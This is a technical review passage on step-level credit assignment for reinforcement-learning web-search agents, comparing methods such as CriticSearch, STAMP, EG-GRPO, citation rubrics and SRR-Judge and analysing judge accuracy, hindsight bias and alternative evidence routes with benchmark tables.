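| Correct answers (%) | Standard supervised | Weighted supervised | Ordinary GRPO | Step-scored GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 28.5 | 30.8 | 33.5 | 37.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 30.4 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 39.1 |
| xbench-2505 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| xbench-2510 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
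| GAIA, text questions | 66.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 | 81.6 |

The average gain is 3.5 points in each stage. BrowseComp is the most informative test because it has more than a thousand questions. The xbench percentages are consistent with sets of 100 questions, so the fall from 73.0 to 72.0 would be a single question. Lu and colleagues say they averaged three evaluations, but the xbench results may come from single evaluations, because all eight are whole numbers and averages of three evaluations on 100 questions would usually contain thirds of a percentage point.

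Two features of the comparison could favour the step scores even if the judge weren't very accurate. If standard supervised training used the same 8,500 runs, as the description suggests, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 wrong answers at full strength. Leaving those answers out might have achieved part of the gain. In the GRPO stage, 800 of the 1,000 questions took at least 100 steps. All eight runs probably fail on many of these, so Dou's point about tied runs applies, and almost any score that varies would help. Shuffling the scores among the steps of each run would test whether it matters which steps get them, but Lu and colleagues don't report doing this.

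### How accurate is the judge?

Across the 8,500 runs, about 4% of the steps in successful runs scored below 1.0, and nearly 10% of the steps in failed runs scored above 1.0. Lu and colleagues use these figures to argue that outcome scores reward bad steps and penalise good ones. But the figures come from the judge's own scores, so they can't show whether those scores are right.

Human labels suggest that both kinds of step are more common. In Fan and colleagues' collection, people marked 12.4% of the steps in successful GAIA runs as wrong and about a quarter of the steps in failed runs as correct. The tasks and run lengths differ, but the rubric probably explains part of the gap, because it lowers a score only for a dismissed clue or a wrong final answer. A step that misreads a page without dismissing a clue keeps its 1.0.

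Lu and colleagues report no comparison with human step labels. Such a check is needed because other models often disagree with people. Three language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, proposed labels to Fan and colleagues' annotators, and the models' proposals matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps.

A single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recovers the clues, scores the steps, and grades the final answers in the tests. If it misunderstands a page while recovering a clue, it may well accept the same misunderstanding from an agent. Its role as grader is less worrying, because it sees only the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It also grades the agent trained with ordinary GRPO. Scoring the steps with another model would be a simple way to test how much the results depend on this one.

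### Judging the whole run afterwards

*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a judge without clues. The judge reads the finished run together with the reference answer and rates each search as good (1) or bad (0). A search is good if it contributes to the answer or finds something partly useful, and bad if it is redundant, goes in the wrong direction, or returns false information because the query was unclear. The judge is frozen during training.

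Each good search gets an equal share of one point, and bad searches get nothing. The method then combines this share with the run's ordinary GRPO advantage:

advantage = 0.25 × share + 0.75 × outcome advantage

In the Stellen run, the judge might rate steps 1 and 3 as good, step 2 as a wrong direction and step 4 as redundant. The two good steps each get a share of 0.5. With an outcome advantage of +2, their final advantage is 1.625, compared with 1.5 for steps 2 and 4, so the judge's ratings make little difference.

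It matters more in failed runs, but may still be too small to make a good step's advantage positive. Suppose one of the four failed runs found the proceedings, misread them, and made no other useful search. That search gets the whole point, and its advantage is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. Training still discourages it, though less than before. If all five runs had failed, the outcome advantage would be zero and the search's advantage would be +0.25.

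With a judge the same size as the policy, the average share of exactly matching answers across four question sets rose from 31.0% to 34.3% for a 3B model and from 35.3% to 38.4% for a 7B model. Part of this gain comes from stability, because training on outcomes alone collapsed after about 400 of 800 steps, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues used the last checkpoint before a collapse.

Unlike Lu and colleagues, they compared their judge with people. Twelve evaluators rated the searches in 20 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on about 80% of the ratings. Qwen2.5-7B, which served as the judge for the 7B policy, agreed with them about as often as an estimate based on ten fresh continuations from each search did. Agreement was lowest when every search received its run's outcome score. If the usual limit of four searches per run applied, the sample contains at most 80 searches, so the 80%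 agreement rate could easily be off by nine points.

### The risk of hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites studies of this hindsight bias in people from as early as 1975, and more recent studies that found similar shifts in language models. A judge that knows the answer, or can read the rest of the run, might also overestimate how predictable the result of a search was.

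Step 2 of the Stellen run was a reasonable search that happened to find nothing. *CriticSearch* instructs its judge to call a search bad if it goes in the wrong direction, so the judge may mark this step down purely because of its result. The *ABSeeker* rubric is more lenient, because reasonable steps keep their 1.0 and exploring a wrong candidate doesn't count as dismissing a clue. But suppose an agent reads an unreliable page claiming that Mara Velten never attended the Arden Congress, and drops the lead. If the congress is on the list of clues, the step scores 0.2, even though dropping the lead was sensible given what the agent knew.

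Some of this does no harm in training. A score meant to measure progress should depend on the result, and the dead end made no progress. Bad luck also averages out over many runs, because a search that usually works gets more good ratings than one that usually fails.

Averaging scores doesn't remove a judge's preference for searches that only make sense to someone who knows the answer. If the agent's first query is "Velten prize Ghent" before it has seen either name, the query is a wild guess, but a judge given the clues would favor it because it leads straight to the right page.

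Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, measured how differently a model searches once it has such information. On 50 training questions, they gave the same model either the question alone, a few pieces of web evidence for the answer as well, or the answer on top of that:

| What the model sees | Correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46% | 17.7 |
| Question and evidence | 82% | 3.5 |
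| Question, evidence and answer | 96% | 2.4 |

The evidence resembles the *ABSeeker* clues. A language model compiled about five pieces of it per question from the question and its reference answer. An agent without the evidence has to explore, and most of its 17.7 steps would look unnecessary compared with a 3.5-step search. When Wu, Kuang and colleagues trained an agent to imitate the model that had the evidence directly, it used its search tools less and did worse than with ordinary GRPO.

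Their own method uses the evidence more cautiously. It computes how probable the model finds each recorded step with and without the evidence, and in failed runs with a negative advantage it multiplies the penalty by

weight = min(P without evidence / P with evidence, 1 + ε)

where ε limits how much the penalty can grow. A step that becomes more probable with the evidence gets a smaller penalty. The evidence can't turn a penalty into a reward, and successful runs keep their ordinary scores. Trained this way, the agent did better than with ordinary GRPO on all three benchmarks, including BrowseComp and GAIA.

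The hindsight problem remains in a weaker form. The search in step 2 is of little use to an informed model, so the penalty for that sensible search would probably grow. The weight is also very sensitive to small changes in token probabilities, because the probability of a step is the product of its token probabilities. If the evidence makes each of 100 tokens 5% more probable, the ratio falls to 1/131 and the penalty almost disappears.

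Another option is to let the judge choose what to examine but not set the score. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge model to pick a segment of the run, then measures that segment's value with fresh continuations. Hindsight could still lead the judge to pick the wrong segment, but a sensible search wouldn't lose credit because the judge rated it poorly. This fits Zhang's recommendation to treat model-based scores as proxies unless someone has checked them against replays.

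### The same steps with and without the answer

If knowing the answer distorts a judge's scores, hiding it should change them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues removed the reference answer from their judge's prompt and again compared its ratings with those of human evaluators. The judge agreed with the evaluators moderately less than before, but still more than the outcome score did.

They also trained the 7B agent with this judge. The agent got 36.6% of answers right on average, compared with 38.4% when the judge could see the answer. Most of the difference comes from Bamboogle, where the score fell from 47.2% to 41.6%. These percentages fit a set of 125 questions, so the drop would be seven questions. On the other three sets, the agent averaged 34.9% when the judge couldn't see the answer and 35.5% when it could, and on HotpotQA the judge without the answer produced the slightly better agent.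 The reference answer may help this judge a little, but the training results are too noisy to show it clearly.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes a larger comparison on failed runs by teams of agents. Experts had marked the step with the decisive mistake in each run, and GPT-4o had to find that step, with or without the reference answer. It read each run all at once, step by step until it noticed a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake.

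| Decisive step found (%) | Shorter runs, with answer | Shorter runs, without | Longer runs, with answer | Longer runs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| By halves | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Giving the judge the answer helps in three of the six comparisons in the table, hurts in two and makes no difference in one, although the paper concludes that it helps in every case. Each difference on the longer runs amounts to a single run. The clear gains are on the shorter runs, when the judge reads step by step or by halves. Having the answer may matter most to a judge that stops before the end of the run, because it can then identify a mistake without seeing the consequences.

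GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones do much better at this task. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52.4% of the shorter runs and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the longer ones. They don't compare results with and without the answer, so the effect of giving a strong judge the answer could be quite different from the effect on GPT-4o.

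Both comparisons use human labels to test whether seeing the answer makes a judge more accurate, so they can't reveal a hindsight bias that is also present in the labels. Fan and colleagues' annotators had the official solutions, for example, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues don't say whether their evaluators saw the reference answers. In *EngTrace* (2025), which covers engineering problems, experts' judgments of whether a solution was sound almost coincided with whether its final answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.974 (0.5 would mean no connection, and 1 a perfect one). Sound reasoning usually leads to right answers, so this needn't be bias, but it shows how hard it is to separate the two.

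Jhang's experiments suggest a more direct test. A model estimates how likely an event is before it learns what happened. It then learns the outcome and has to make the same prediction from the original situation alone. The procedure is repeated with a different outcome, and the hindsight shift is the average change:

shift = ½ × [(after outcome 1 − before) + (after outcome 2 − before)]

A judge could rate the agent's reasoning and search query three times, first without seeing any result, then with a useful page, and then with a useless one. If the judge is rating only whether the search was reasonable, the three ratings should match. Repeating the test with the reference answer in the prompt would show how much the answer changes the ratings. Telling the judge to ignore the result and the answer may not stop them from affecting its rating, so a practical scoring system could collect the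 first rating before revealing either.

The judge still needs the retrieved page to decide whether the agent read it correctly. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varies what a judge is shown and reports that a reference answer doesn't substitute for the source.

### If the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer can do more damage here than under ordinary GRPO, because the recovery model is prompted to find proof for it and isn't given the option of reporting that it is false. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judge models tend to confirm a hypothesis in their prompt, and examines whether they still do so when they can gather evidence themselves; its title suggests that they do.

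Suppose the stored answer to the Stellen question is "Bruges". The recovery model might find a later prize that Velten received there and list it as a clue. An agent that finds this prize, correctly notes that it wasn't her first, and rejects Bruges could score 0.2 for that step and would then score 0 for answering "Ghent". An agent that accepts the later prize would score 1.8 for that step and 2.0 for answering "Bruges". As with IGPO, training would penalise good steps even if all the runs answered "Ghent".

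Clue recovery could also help find such errors before training. If a model searches for support and can't connect the answer to every condition, that is a good reason to flag the question. Lu and colleagues say they keep clues that pass verification on the web, but they don't report how many questions failed this step or whether people checked any clues.

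## Evidence graphs and several routes to one answer

Developers often generate training questions with a program that starts from an evidence graph, a network of known facts. The graph's points are entities (people, places, works and so on), and each link is a single fact connecting two of them. The program picks a path or a small tree through the graph, hides the names along the way, and turns the result into a question. The facts that lead to the answer are therefore known before any agent sees the question, so no model has to recover them afterwards. *ABSeeker*, by contrast, uses a model to recover its clues. For the Stellen question, the graph would run from the bridge to Mara Velten and from her to Ghent.

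Several methods credit a step that finds part of the evidence graph. They have trouble with runs like the Stellen one, which reaches the right answer without finding the facts in the graph.

### From a cited page back to a search

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, train an agent that has to cite the web pages its final answer relies on. They score the steps after the run has finished:

1. A verifier (GPT-5.1) reads up to 15 cited pages and compares them with the graph. An entity that the question doesn't name counts as found if a cited page supports it. A fact counts as verified if the cited pages support both the fact and the two entities it connects.
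2. Each found entity and each verified fact earns 0.03, which the cited pages that support it share equally.
3. Each page passes its share to the step that first surfaced it, even if the agent opened the page later.
4. A step's credit c is the sum of these shares, up to a limit of 0.10.

The credit then adjusts the run's ordinary GRPO advantage A:

new advantage = A × (1 + c) if A is positive, A × (1 − c) if A is negative

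Since c is at most 0.10, the sign can't change. Steps without credit keep A, so no step loses anything, although Xu and colleagues describe the method as redistributing the advantage.

Suppose an agent on the reference route finds a page that names Velten as the bridge's designer, but later misreads her biography and answers "Antwerp". If one of the five attempts is correct, this run's advantage is −0.5. If the page is the only cited one that supports her identity and her link to the bridge, the first search gets a credit of 0.06, which raises its advantage only slightly, to −0.47. In the successful run, the same search's advantage would have risen by a similarly small amount, from +2 to +2.12.

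Xu and colleagues credit the search that surfaced a page, not the step that opened it, because they consider writing a good query the hardest part of the task. A bridge document earns credit only if the agent cites it and the graph contains its information. The total credit can't exceed 0.03 for each entity and fact in the graph, so an agent gains nothing by searching longer or finding the same page again.

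If all runs on a question get the same score, A is zero and the credit has no effect. STAMP therefore can't help on questions that every run fails, but it does no harm if the stored answer is wrongly "Bruges" and all five runs answer "Ghent".

### What STAMP achieved

Xu and colleagues first checked whether finding the graph's contents correlates with answering correctly. Agents were right in 69.1% of runs where they verified at least one fact, 30.8% of runs where they found only entities, and 18.0% of runs where they found neither. In most steps, including 83.5% of those in correct runs, they found nothing that was in the graph.

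They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,600 generated questions with live web search:

| Correct answers (%) | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 18.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 |
| With STAMP | 20.9 | 36.3 | 73.0 |
| With STAMP, word matching instead of a verifier | 15.6 | 26.6 | 65.0 |
| With STAMP, limit of 0.05 per step | 17.9 | 29.1 | 71.0 |
| With STAMP, limit of 0.15 per step | 16.3 | 27.7 | 65.0 |

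The verifier seems good enough. People checked its judgments in 200 runs and agreed with 96.0% of those on entities and 97.3% of those on facts. Assigning step credit by simple word matching made the agent worse than giving no step credit.

The last two rows are harder to explain. Ordinary GRPO is equivalent to a limit of zero, so a limit of 0.05 should give results between the first two rows, but on BrowseComp it did worse than either. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.15 affects only steps that find more than three entities or facts, yet it lowered the score by 4.6 points. Training runs probably vary by several points for unrelated reasons, and Xu and colleagues don't report repeating them. But adding STAMP to two other reward schemes also improved the overall score, by 1.2 and 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

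### Scoring newly found claims

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, turn the graph into a list of separate claims, such as "The Carpe Diem Tour concluded in 2012". A judge model reads what the agent's tools returned and finds the earliest place that explicitly states each claim. The agent doesn't have to cite the page. If a question has K claims, a step scores

stepₜ = number of claims first found at step t / K

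The method passes credit back to earlier steps as IGPO does, but with a discount γ of 0.95. It then standardises the resulting totals among steps where the agents had already found exactly the same claims. If there are too few such steps, it compares steps with the same *number* of claims found, and failing that, all steps on the question. This matches situations more directly than A²TGPO's comparison by position.

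The step's final advantage is

run's advantage + 0.5 × step's advantage

with the step's advantage limited to between −5 and 5. Because the method adds the two, a good search in a failed run can end up with a positive advantage, which STAMP rules out. The agent can also learn from a question that every run fails.

The average results over five test sets favour EG-GRPO:

| Average correct answers (%) | 4B model | 30B model |
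|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| STAMP | 28.2 | 32.7 |
| EG-GRPO | 32.3 | 34.3 |

Luo and colleagues trained the STAMP agents themselves, with different starting data from Xu and colleagues, so the scores in the two papers aren't comparable. Carefully matching situations may not matter much, because the 4B model still averaged 31.6% when they compared all steps on a question with each other. Some of the improvement may come simply from rewarding the agent for continuing to search, because tool use fell more gradually during training with EG-GRPO than with ordinary GRPO.

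In a small check of 67 claims from ten runs, the judge agreed with people 91.0% of the time on whether the agent had found a claim, with a margin of error of about seven points.

### A correct run with no coverage

Coverage is the share of the reference facts that a run finds. Luo and colleagues measured it in eight runs on each of 320 questions, and the median was 42.0% for correct runs and 26.3% for wrong ones. So coverage is somewhat informative about whether a run succeeds.

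It can still be completely wrong about a particular run. Suppose the reference facts for the Stellen question are the designer's name and her biography's record of the prize. The correct run finds neither, so its coverage is 0 of 2. The proceedings record the same prize but don't name Velten, and a judge that requires the stored wording won't count them. The *ABSeeker* rubric would leave the run's search steps at their base score of 1.0. STAMP might give steps 3 and 4 a little credit if the graph lists Ghent as an entity to find, but step 1 would get none.

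The problem is worse for failed runs, which have no correct answer to make up for it. Suppose the agent makes five attempts of four searches each:

- The first is the correct Stellen run.
- The second takes the reference route and finds both facts in its first two searches, but then misreads the biography and answers "Antwerp".
- The third finds the congress and the proceedings, misreads them, and also answers "Antwerp".
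- The other two find nothing useful.

The second and third runs searched equally well and made the same mistake. These are the advantages of the first search in each run, leaving aside the steps that only write an answer:

| First search of | Outcome only | STAMP | EG-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run, other route | +2 | +2 | +1.88 |
| Failed run, reference route | −0.5 | −0.47 | +1.5 |
| Failed run, other route | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.63 |

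EG-GRPO strongly encourages one of the two good searches in failed runs and discourages the other. The difference is large because only one of the 17 searches that start with no claims found leads to any, which puts that search four standard deviations above the average. STAMP hardly distinguishes between the two searches, mainly because its credit is so small. Over many questions, an agent trained with EG-GRPO may learn to search in the order the question generator linked its facts, even when there is a quicker way.

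### Partial credit only for wrong answers

One way to protect correct runs is to use coverage only when the answer is wrong. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, do this with a model that writes its own training questions. Each question comes from a path through Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the entities on the path before the answer serve as waypoints. A correct run scores 1 however it got there. A wrong run that keeps to the required format scores

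0.3 × coverage / highest coverage in the group

where coverage is the share of waypoint names that appear in the agent's reasoning.

In one of their examples, the agent has to name the organization that preserves papers associated with a member of an early American expedition. It identifies the expedition, its leader and the right member, George Hunter, but answers "National Anthropological Archives" instead of "American Philosophical Society". It names three of the four waypoints, so its coverage is 0.75. If no other run did better, it scores the full 0.3.

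If the only hidden waypoint in the Stellen question is Mara Velten, the five runs above score 1, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, and their advantages are +1.91, +0.10, −0.67, −0.67 and −0.67. The correct run, which took the other route, loses very little. The failed run on that route has a lower advantage than the −0.5 it had under ordinary GRPO, because the group's average has risen.

If all five runs had failed, the same scheme would have had a much larger effect. The scores might be 0, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, and standardising would turn the 0.3 into an advantage of +2, as much as a correct answer usually gets. The same happens if the stored answer is wrongly "Bruges" and all five runs answer "Ghent". All the runs then count as wrong, so the protection for correct runs doesn't apply, and training favours the run that happened to mention Velten.

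Matching names exactly also causes errors. "Velten" alone isn't counted as a mention of "Mara Velten", but a guess that contains the full name is counted. The correlation between coverage and correct answers was near zero or negative early in training and rose to only 0.16. Wu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may partly reflect how long or how intensively an agent searches. The score applies to the whole run, so it doesn't identify which search was useful.

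The partial credit improved results slightly. With Qwen3-8B, the average over seven question sets was 54.9% for the original self-play method, 55.2% with questions built from Wikidata paths, and 56.1% after adding the waypoint score. The averages varied by 0.1 to 0.2 across repeated runs, so the last increase is probably real.

It may not carry over to harder searches. E-GRPO, an earlier method, rewards a run for the share of reference entities it identifies. On BrowseComp, Xu and colleagues got 15.9% with E-GRPO and 18.9% with ordinary GRPO. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) applied E-GRPO only to wrong answers. For their larger model, they report 13.1% with E-GRPO and 16.0% with GRPO, although E-GRPO did slightly better on two of their other test sets.

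### Storing several routes

The graph could also contain more than one route. Coverage would then be the best match:

coverage = highest share of facts found on any stored route

A second route for the Stellen question might consist of the bridge's win at the Arden Congress and the record of the prize in the proceedings. The correct run would then have coverage of 2 out of 2, and the failed run that misread the proceedings would get as much credit as the one that misread the biography. The program should keep the routes separate, because if it put all four facts on one list, a complete run on either route would get only 2 out of 4.

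Best-match scoring undervalues runs that switch routes. An agent might learn Velten's name, search for her, and find the congress proceedings. It then has everything it needs, but its coverage is only one half because it has one fact from each route. A graph could handle this by joining the routes where they meet and counting the facts still missing on the shortest way to complete the chain. That count would measure progress better, but it requires knowing how facts from different routes fit together.

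Short routes are another problem, because a run that finds the only fact in a one-fact route gets full coverage, while a run halfway along a four-fact route gets 50%. Each additional route also makes a useless search more likely to match something.

A developer would also have to find the other routes, and could collect them from correct runs, much as Wu, Xie and colleagues pooled the documents that correct runs had retrieved. But correct runs also contain dead ends and lucky guesses, and they include only routes that the agent can already complete. A failed run that follows a promising new route would still get no credit for it. None of the methods in this section scores runs by the best match over several stored routes, so how much this would help is unknown.

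### Estimating which facts help

It may be possible to do without a stored route and let the runs themselves show which facts are useful. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes an agent, FactAgent, that writes down the facts it finds as short statements. A program groups statements that mean the same thing. If a fact occurs in N runs on a question, and S of these runs are correct, its value is

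value = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − share of all runs that are correct

The added 0.5 and 1 keep the estimate from being 0 or 1 after a single run. A step's score is based on how much its new facts increase the tanh of the sum of these values. The step that writes down the facts keeps 80% of the score, and the search that found them gets 20%.

One of the five Stellen runs is correct. The record in the proceedings occurs in that run and in one wrong run, so its value is 1.5/3 − 0.2 = +0.30. This method therefore gives credit for the other route even though nobody stored it. Velten's name occurs only in one wrong run, so its value is 0.5/2 − 0.2 = +0.05.

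But suppose the agent also wrote down an irrelevant fact from the dead end in step 2 of the correct run, and no other run found it. Its value would be 1.5/2 − 0.2 = +0.55, nearly twice that of the proceedings. The method doesn't distinguish a fact that caused the success from one that merely accompanied it. More runs would separate the two better, because the irrelevant fact would eventually appear in failed runs too. FactAgent trains with six runs per question. Its average was 48.5% with four runs, 51.2% with six, and 51.4% with eight.

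The formula also gives odd values when all runs have the same outcome. If all five fail, a fact found by only one run has a value of +0.25 and a fact found by all five has +0.08, so the agent earns credit for writing down anything, especially something unusual. If all five succeed, the values are −0.25 and −0.08, so a run that reached the answer by a rare route would get larger penalties for its facts than runs on the common route. Both problems arise because the formula pulls every estimate towards one half. Pulling the estimates towards the group's own success rate instead would remove both problems.

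With Qwen2.5-7B, FactAgent got 51.2% of answers exactly right on average over seven question sets, compared with 40.5% when trained on outcomes alone. The difference probably overstates the benefit of knowing which facts are useful. FactAgent's context holds only its latest search result and the facts it has written down, so it has to learn to write down what it needs. Training on outcomes alone didn't reliably teach it this, and that version did worse than Search-R1 (43.2%), which keeps its full search history. Almost any reward for writing down facts might have closed part of the 10.7-point gap.

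### How common are other routes?

The failure described above would rarely matter if nearly every correct run used the reference facts. The strongest evidence that correct runs do this comes from *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared six agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, using its fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, people had marked the documents whose content is enough to derive the answer, 2.9 on average.

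On 366 questions, some agents found these reference documents and others didn't. The agents that found them were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The comparison is between agents on the same question, so the difference isn't simply due to easy questions having easy-to-find documents. Stronger agents may be better at both searching and reasoning, but this could hardly explain such a large difference.

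The result shows that agents rarely succeeded without a reference document, but it is much weaker evidence of how they got to it. Reference documents establish the answer, so they usually come at the end of a route, and an agent can take many routes to the same final page. If the congress proceedings were among the reference documents, the Stellen run would count as having found those documents, even though its coverage of the reference facts is 0 of 2.

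A fixed collection may also make other final pages look rarer than they are. On the open web, the same fact may appear in a newspaper archive, a museum catalogue or a page in another language. If the collection lacks those pages, the agent's failure looks like evidence that it needed the reference documents. The 2.2% therefore applies to routes in the collection and could be higher on the live web.

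The STAMP results, which come from live web searches, suggest that it is. Runs that found nothing in the graph still had the right answer 18.0% of the time. But this figure doesn't estimate how common other routes are, because the questions were different and the verifier read only cited pages. An agent that found the reference facts but didn't cite them would count as having found nothing. Some agents may also have guessed or remembered the answer.

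EG-GRPO also shows that runs can answer correctly without finding every reference claim. The median coverage of correct runs was 42.0%, so about half of them covered even less. It is unclear whether these runs had other good evidence or skipped part of the question.

### Shortcuts and remembered answers

An agent can skip part of the work on one of Luo and colleagues' questions, which is to name the journal that published a writer's research on African literature with the word "polyphony" in it. The question also includes a clue about a European tour that visited the writer's continent and ended in the year a film about a US president came out. Four of the seven claims in the reference evidence concern the tour and the film. An agent that ignores them and searches directly for the article could find the journal immediately, but it would cover at most 3 of the 7 claims (43%), about the same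 share as the median correct run.

This is a shortcut, because the agent gets the right answer without checking every condition. It works as long as only one article fits the remaining description. In the Stellen example, an agent would take a shortcut if it found that Velten had won *a* prize in Ghent and didn't check that it was her first. The original Stellen run doesn't do this, because its pages support every link from the bridge to the congress and from the congress to the designer's first prize.

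Zhang, Lv and colleagues designed their Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) to detect such gaps. A language model breaks the question into statements with placeholders, such as "X designed the Stellen Bridge" and "X received her first prize in Y". A statement counts only if the run passes three checks:

- The final response names everything the placeholders stand for.
- The cited pages support the statement with those names filled in.
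- A chain of supported statements connects it to the agent's answer.

The last check prevents an agent from collecting true but unrelated facts. The names don't have to match the stored ones, so the rubric is more flexible than a fixed list and can accept an entity the question writer didn't have in mind if it fits the description.

The Stellen run still scores 0 of 2, because it never names the designer and both statements contain X. It doesn't need her name, since "the designer of the bridge" is enough to follow the chain. The rubric is based on the structure of the question, so a valid route loses points if it avoids one of the question's hidden entities.

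Zhang, Lv and colleagues use the rubric only for correct runs. Wrong answers score 0, and correct ones score

0.7 + 0.3 × rubric share / highest rubric share in the group

If the Stellen run is the only correct one of the five, it may score 0.7, but standardising still gives it an advantage of +2. If the other four are also correct and satisfy the whole rubric, the scores are 0.7, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the Stellen run gets −2. Training would then strongly discourage a correct and well-supported run. STAMP could not impose this penalty, because it never lowers a correct run's advantage.

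It isn't clear whether the rubric makes better agents. In Zhang, Lv and colleagues' experiments with a 30B model, it raised the BrowseComp score from 16.0% to 17.9%, and from 18.9% to 24.8% with twice the context length. Xu and colleagues tried the same training method with their own data and got 18.3%, compared with 18.9% for ordinary GRPO.

A rubric can also fail to detect when an agent remembered the answer. An agent might already know that the answer is Ghent, look for pages that support it, and cite them properly. *FORT-Searcher* tests for this by checking whether the agent names the answer before any page has shown it. If the agent writes "probably Ghent" in step 1 of the Stellen run and only finds the proceedings in step 3, the search confirmed an answer the agent had already guessed or remembered.

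This test isn't conclusive either. A model may have memorized the answer without writing it down, and that memory may still shape its searches. It can also work out an answer that no page states directly, such as a person's age from two dates, which is good research rather than recall. And a guess that the agent later confirms may be reliable, even if the run is weak evidence of how well the agent can find answers it hasn't memorized.

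The tests work better together if the checker follows the run's own chain of evidence instead of the reference route. In the Stellen run, "Ghent" appears on a page before the agent names it, and the pages support every link between the bridge and the answer, so the run took a valid route. If the proceedings mentioned a prize but not that it was her first, one of those links would lack support. If the agent had named Ghent before seeing the proceedings, the pages could still prove the answer, but they wouldn't show that the searches led the agent to it.

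## Judging steps without the answer

People ask a research agent questions because they don't know the answers, so in everyday use there is no reference answer to score the agent's steps against. The scores described so far all depend on a reference answer, either directly or through a reference route. A developer can compute them on test questions with known answers, or use such questions to train a judge model and then apply it to questions without known answers.

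Such a judge can measure different things depending on when it reads the step. If it rates a search before the search runs, the agent still has time to make a better one. These ratings mostly measure soundness. The results aren't available yet, so a sensible query that leads nowhere, like step 2 of the Stellen run, should still get a good rating. If the judge reads the run after it has ended, it also has the results of each search, so it can detect that the agent misread a page ten steps earlier. But with the results available, its ratings easily mix soundness with progress. They also come too late to help that run, and can only be used to choose between finished runs or train the next agent.

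### Rating a search before it runs

In *SRR-Judge*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a judge that rates each step of a web-search agent before the search runs. The judge reads the question, the earlier steps with their results, and the agent's current reasoning and query. It gives one rating from 1 to 5, based on four criteria:

- The reasoning is easy to follow and free of redundancy.
- The step fits the earlier ones and advances the task.
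- The query reflects what the agent is trying to find and uses suitable keywords. If the step is the final answer, it must be faithful to the pages the agent has read.
- The step covers the main points of the question and leaves little room for improvement.

If the rating is below 4, the judge also rewrites the reasoning and the query, and the agent continues from the rewritten version.

To get ratings for training, the researchers collected runs by four models on 6,050 questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated every step five times without seeing the reference answer, and the most common rating became the label. The researchers then used the reference answers to remove runs whose average rating conflicted with whether the final answer was correct, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two as the threshold. They trained a 32B model on the remaining runs.

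This filter removes the runs whose search quality doesn't match their outcome, such as a careful run that misread its last page or a careless one that guessed right. A separate judgment of the steps is most useful for those runs. However, a wrong reference answer does less harm here than in the earlier methods. If the stored answer to the Stellen question is "Bruges", a highly rated run that answers "Ghent" drops out of the training data, but none of its steps gets a worse label.

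DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the lowest rating, 1, to only nine steps, so the researchers made 10,000 more examples by attaching reasoning and a query from elsewhere to an unrelated run. The judge therefore learned to give a 1 almost entirely from searches that belong to another question, a mistake real agents rarely make.

### Do the ratings predict correct answers?

Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested the judge on 3,736 runs. The average rating of a run's steps correlated at 0.479 with whether its answer was correct, and the rating of the last step correlated at 0.495. Both correlations were higher than those of any other judge they tried, including DeepSeek-V3.1. At this level, the ratings account for a little under a quarter of the variation in correctness.

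The researchers point out that a judge of soundness can't be expected to predict success perfectly, because the outcome also depends on what the search engine returns. But part of the correlation may have little to do with individual steps. The runs came from four models of very different strength and from four sets of questions, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising a stronger model or an easier question. At the last step, the judge can also compare the agent's answer with the evidence, which makes that rating close to a judgment of the outcome. Ratings of the first step were much worse at predicting success.

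In one printed example, the question asks for an artist who was briefly married to a poet with an engineering background and who founded a school for her art in a village in the 1980s. The agent's first query is "poets born September 1938 to 1941". The judge gives it a 3 and recommends focusing on the school, but its replacement query is also about the poet. Most of the next eight searches are about poets too, and none finds the answer. At step 10, the agent proposes its original query again. This time the judge gives it a 2 and replaces it with "pottery school founded 1980s village". Pottery is a guess, since the question never mentions it, but the search immediately finds Evelyne Porret, the right answer.

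Three steps later, the agent has confirmed every clue and proposes one more search, for Porret's full name. The judge gives this search a 5, although the first scoring criterion penalises redundancy.

Letting the judge rewrite weak steps helped a weaker agent and hurt a stronger one:

| Correct answers (%) | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B alone | 5.4 | 23.4 | 46.0 |
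| QwQ-32B with the judge | 9.1 | 29.2 | 53.3 |
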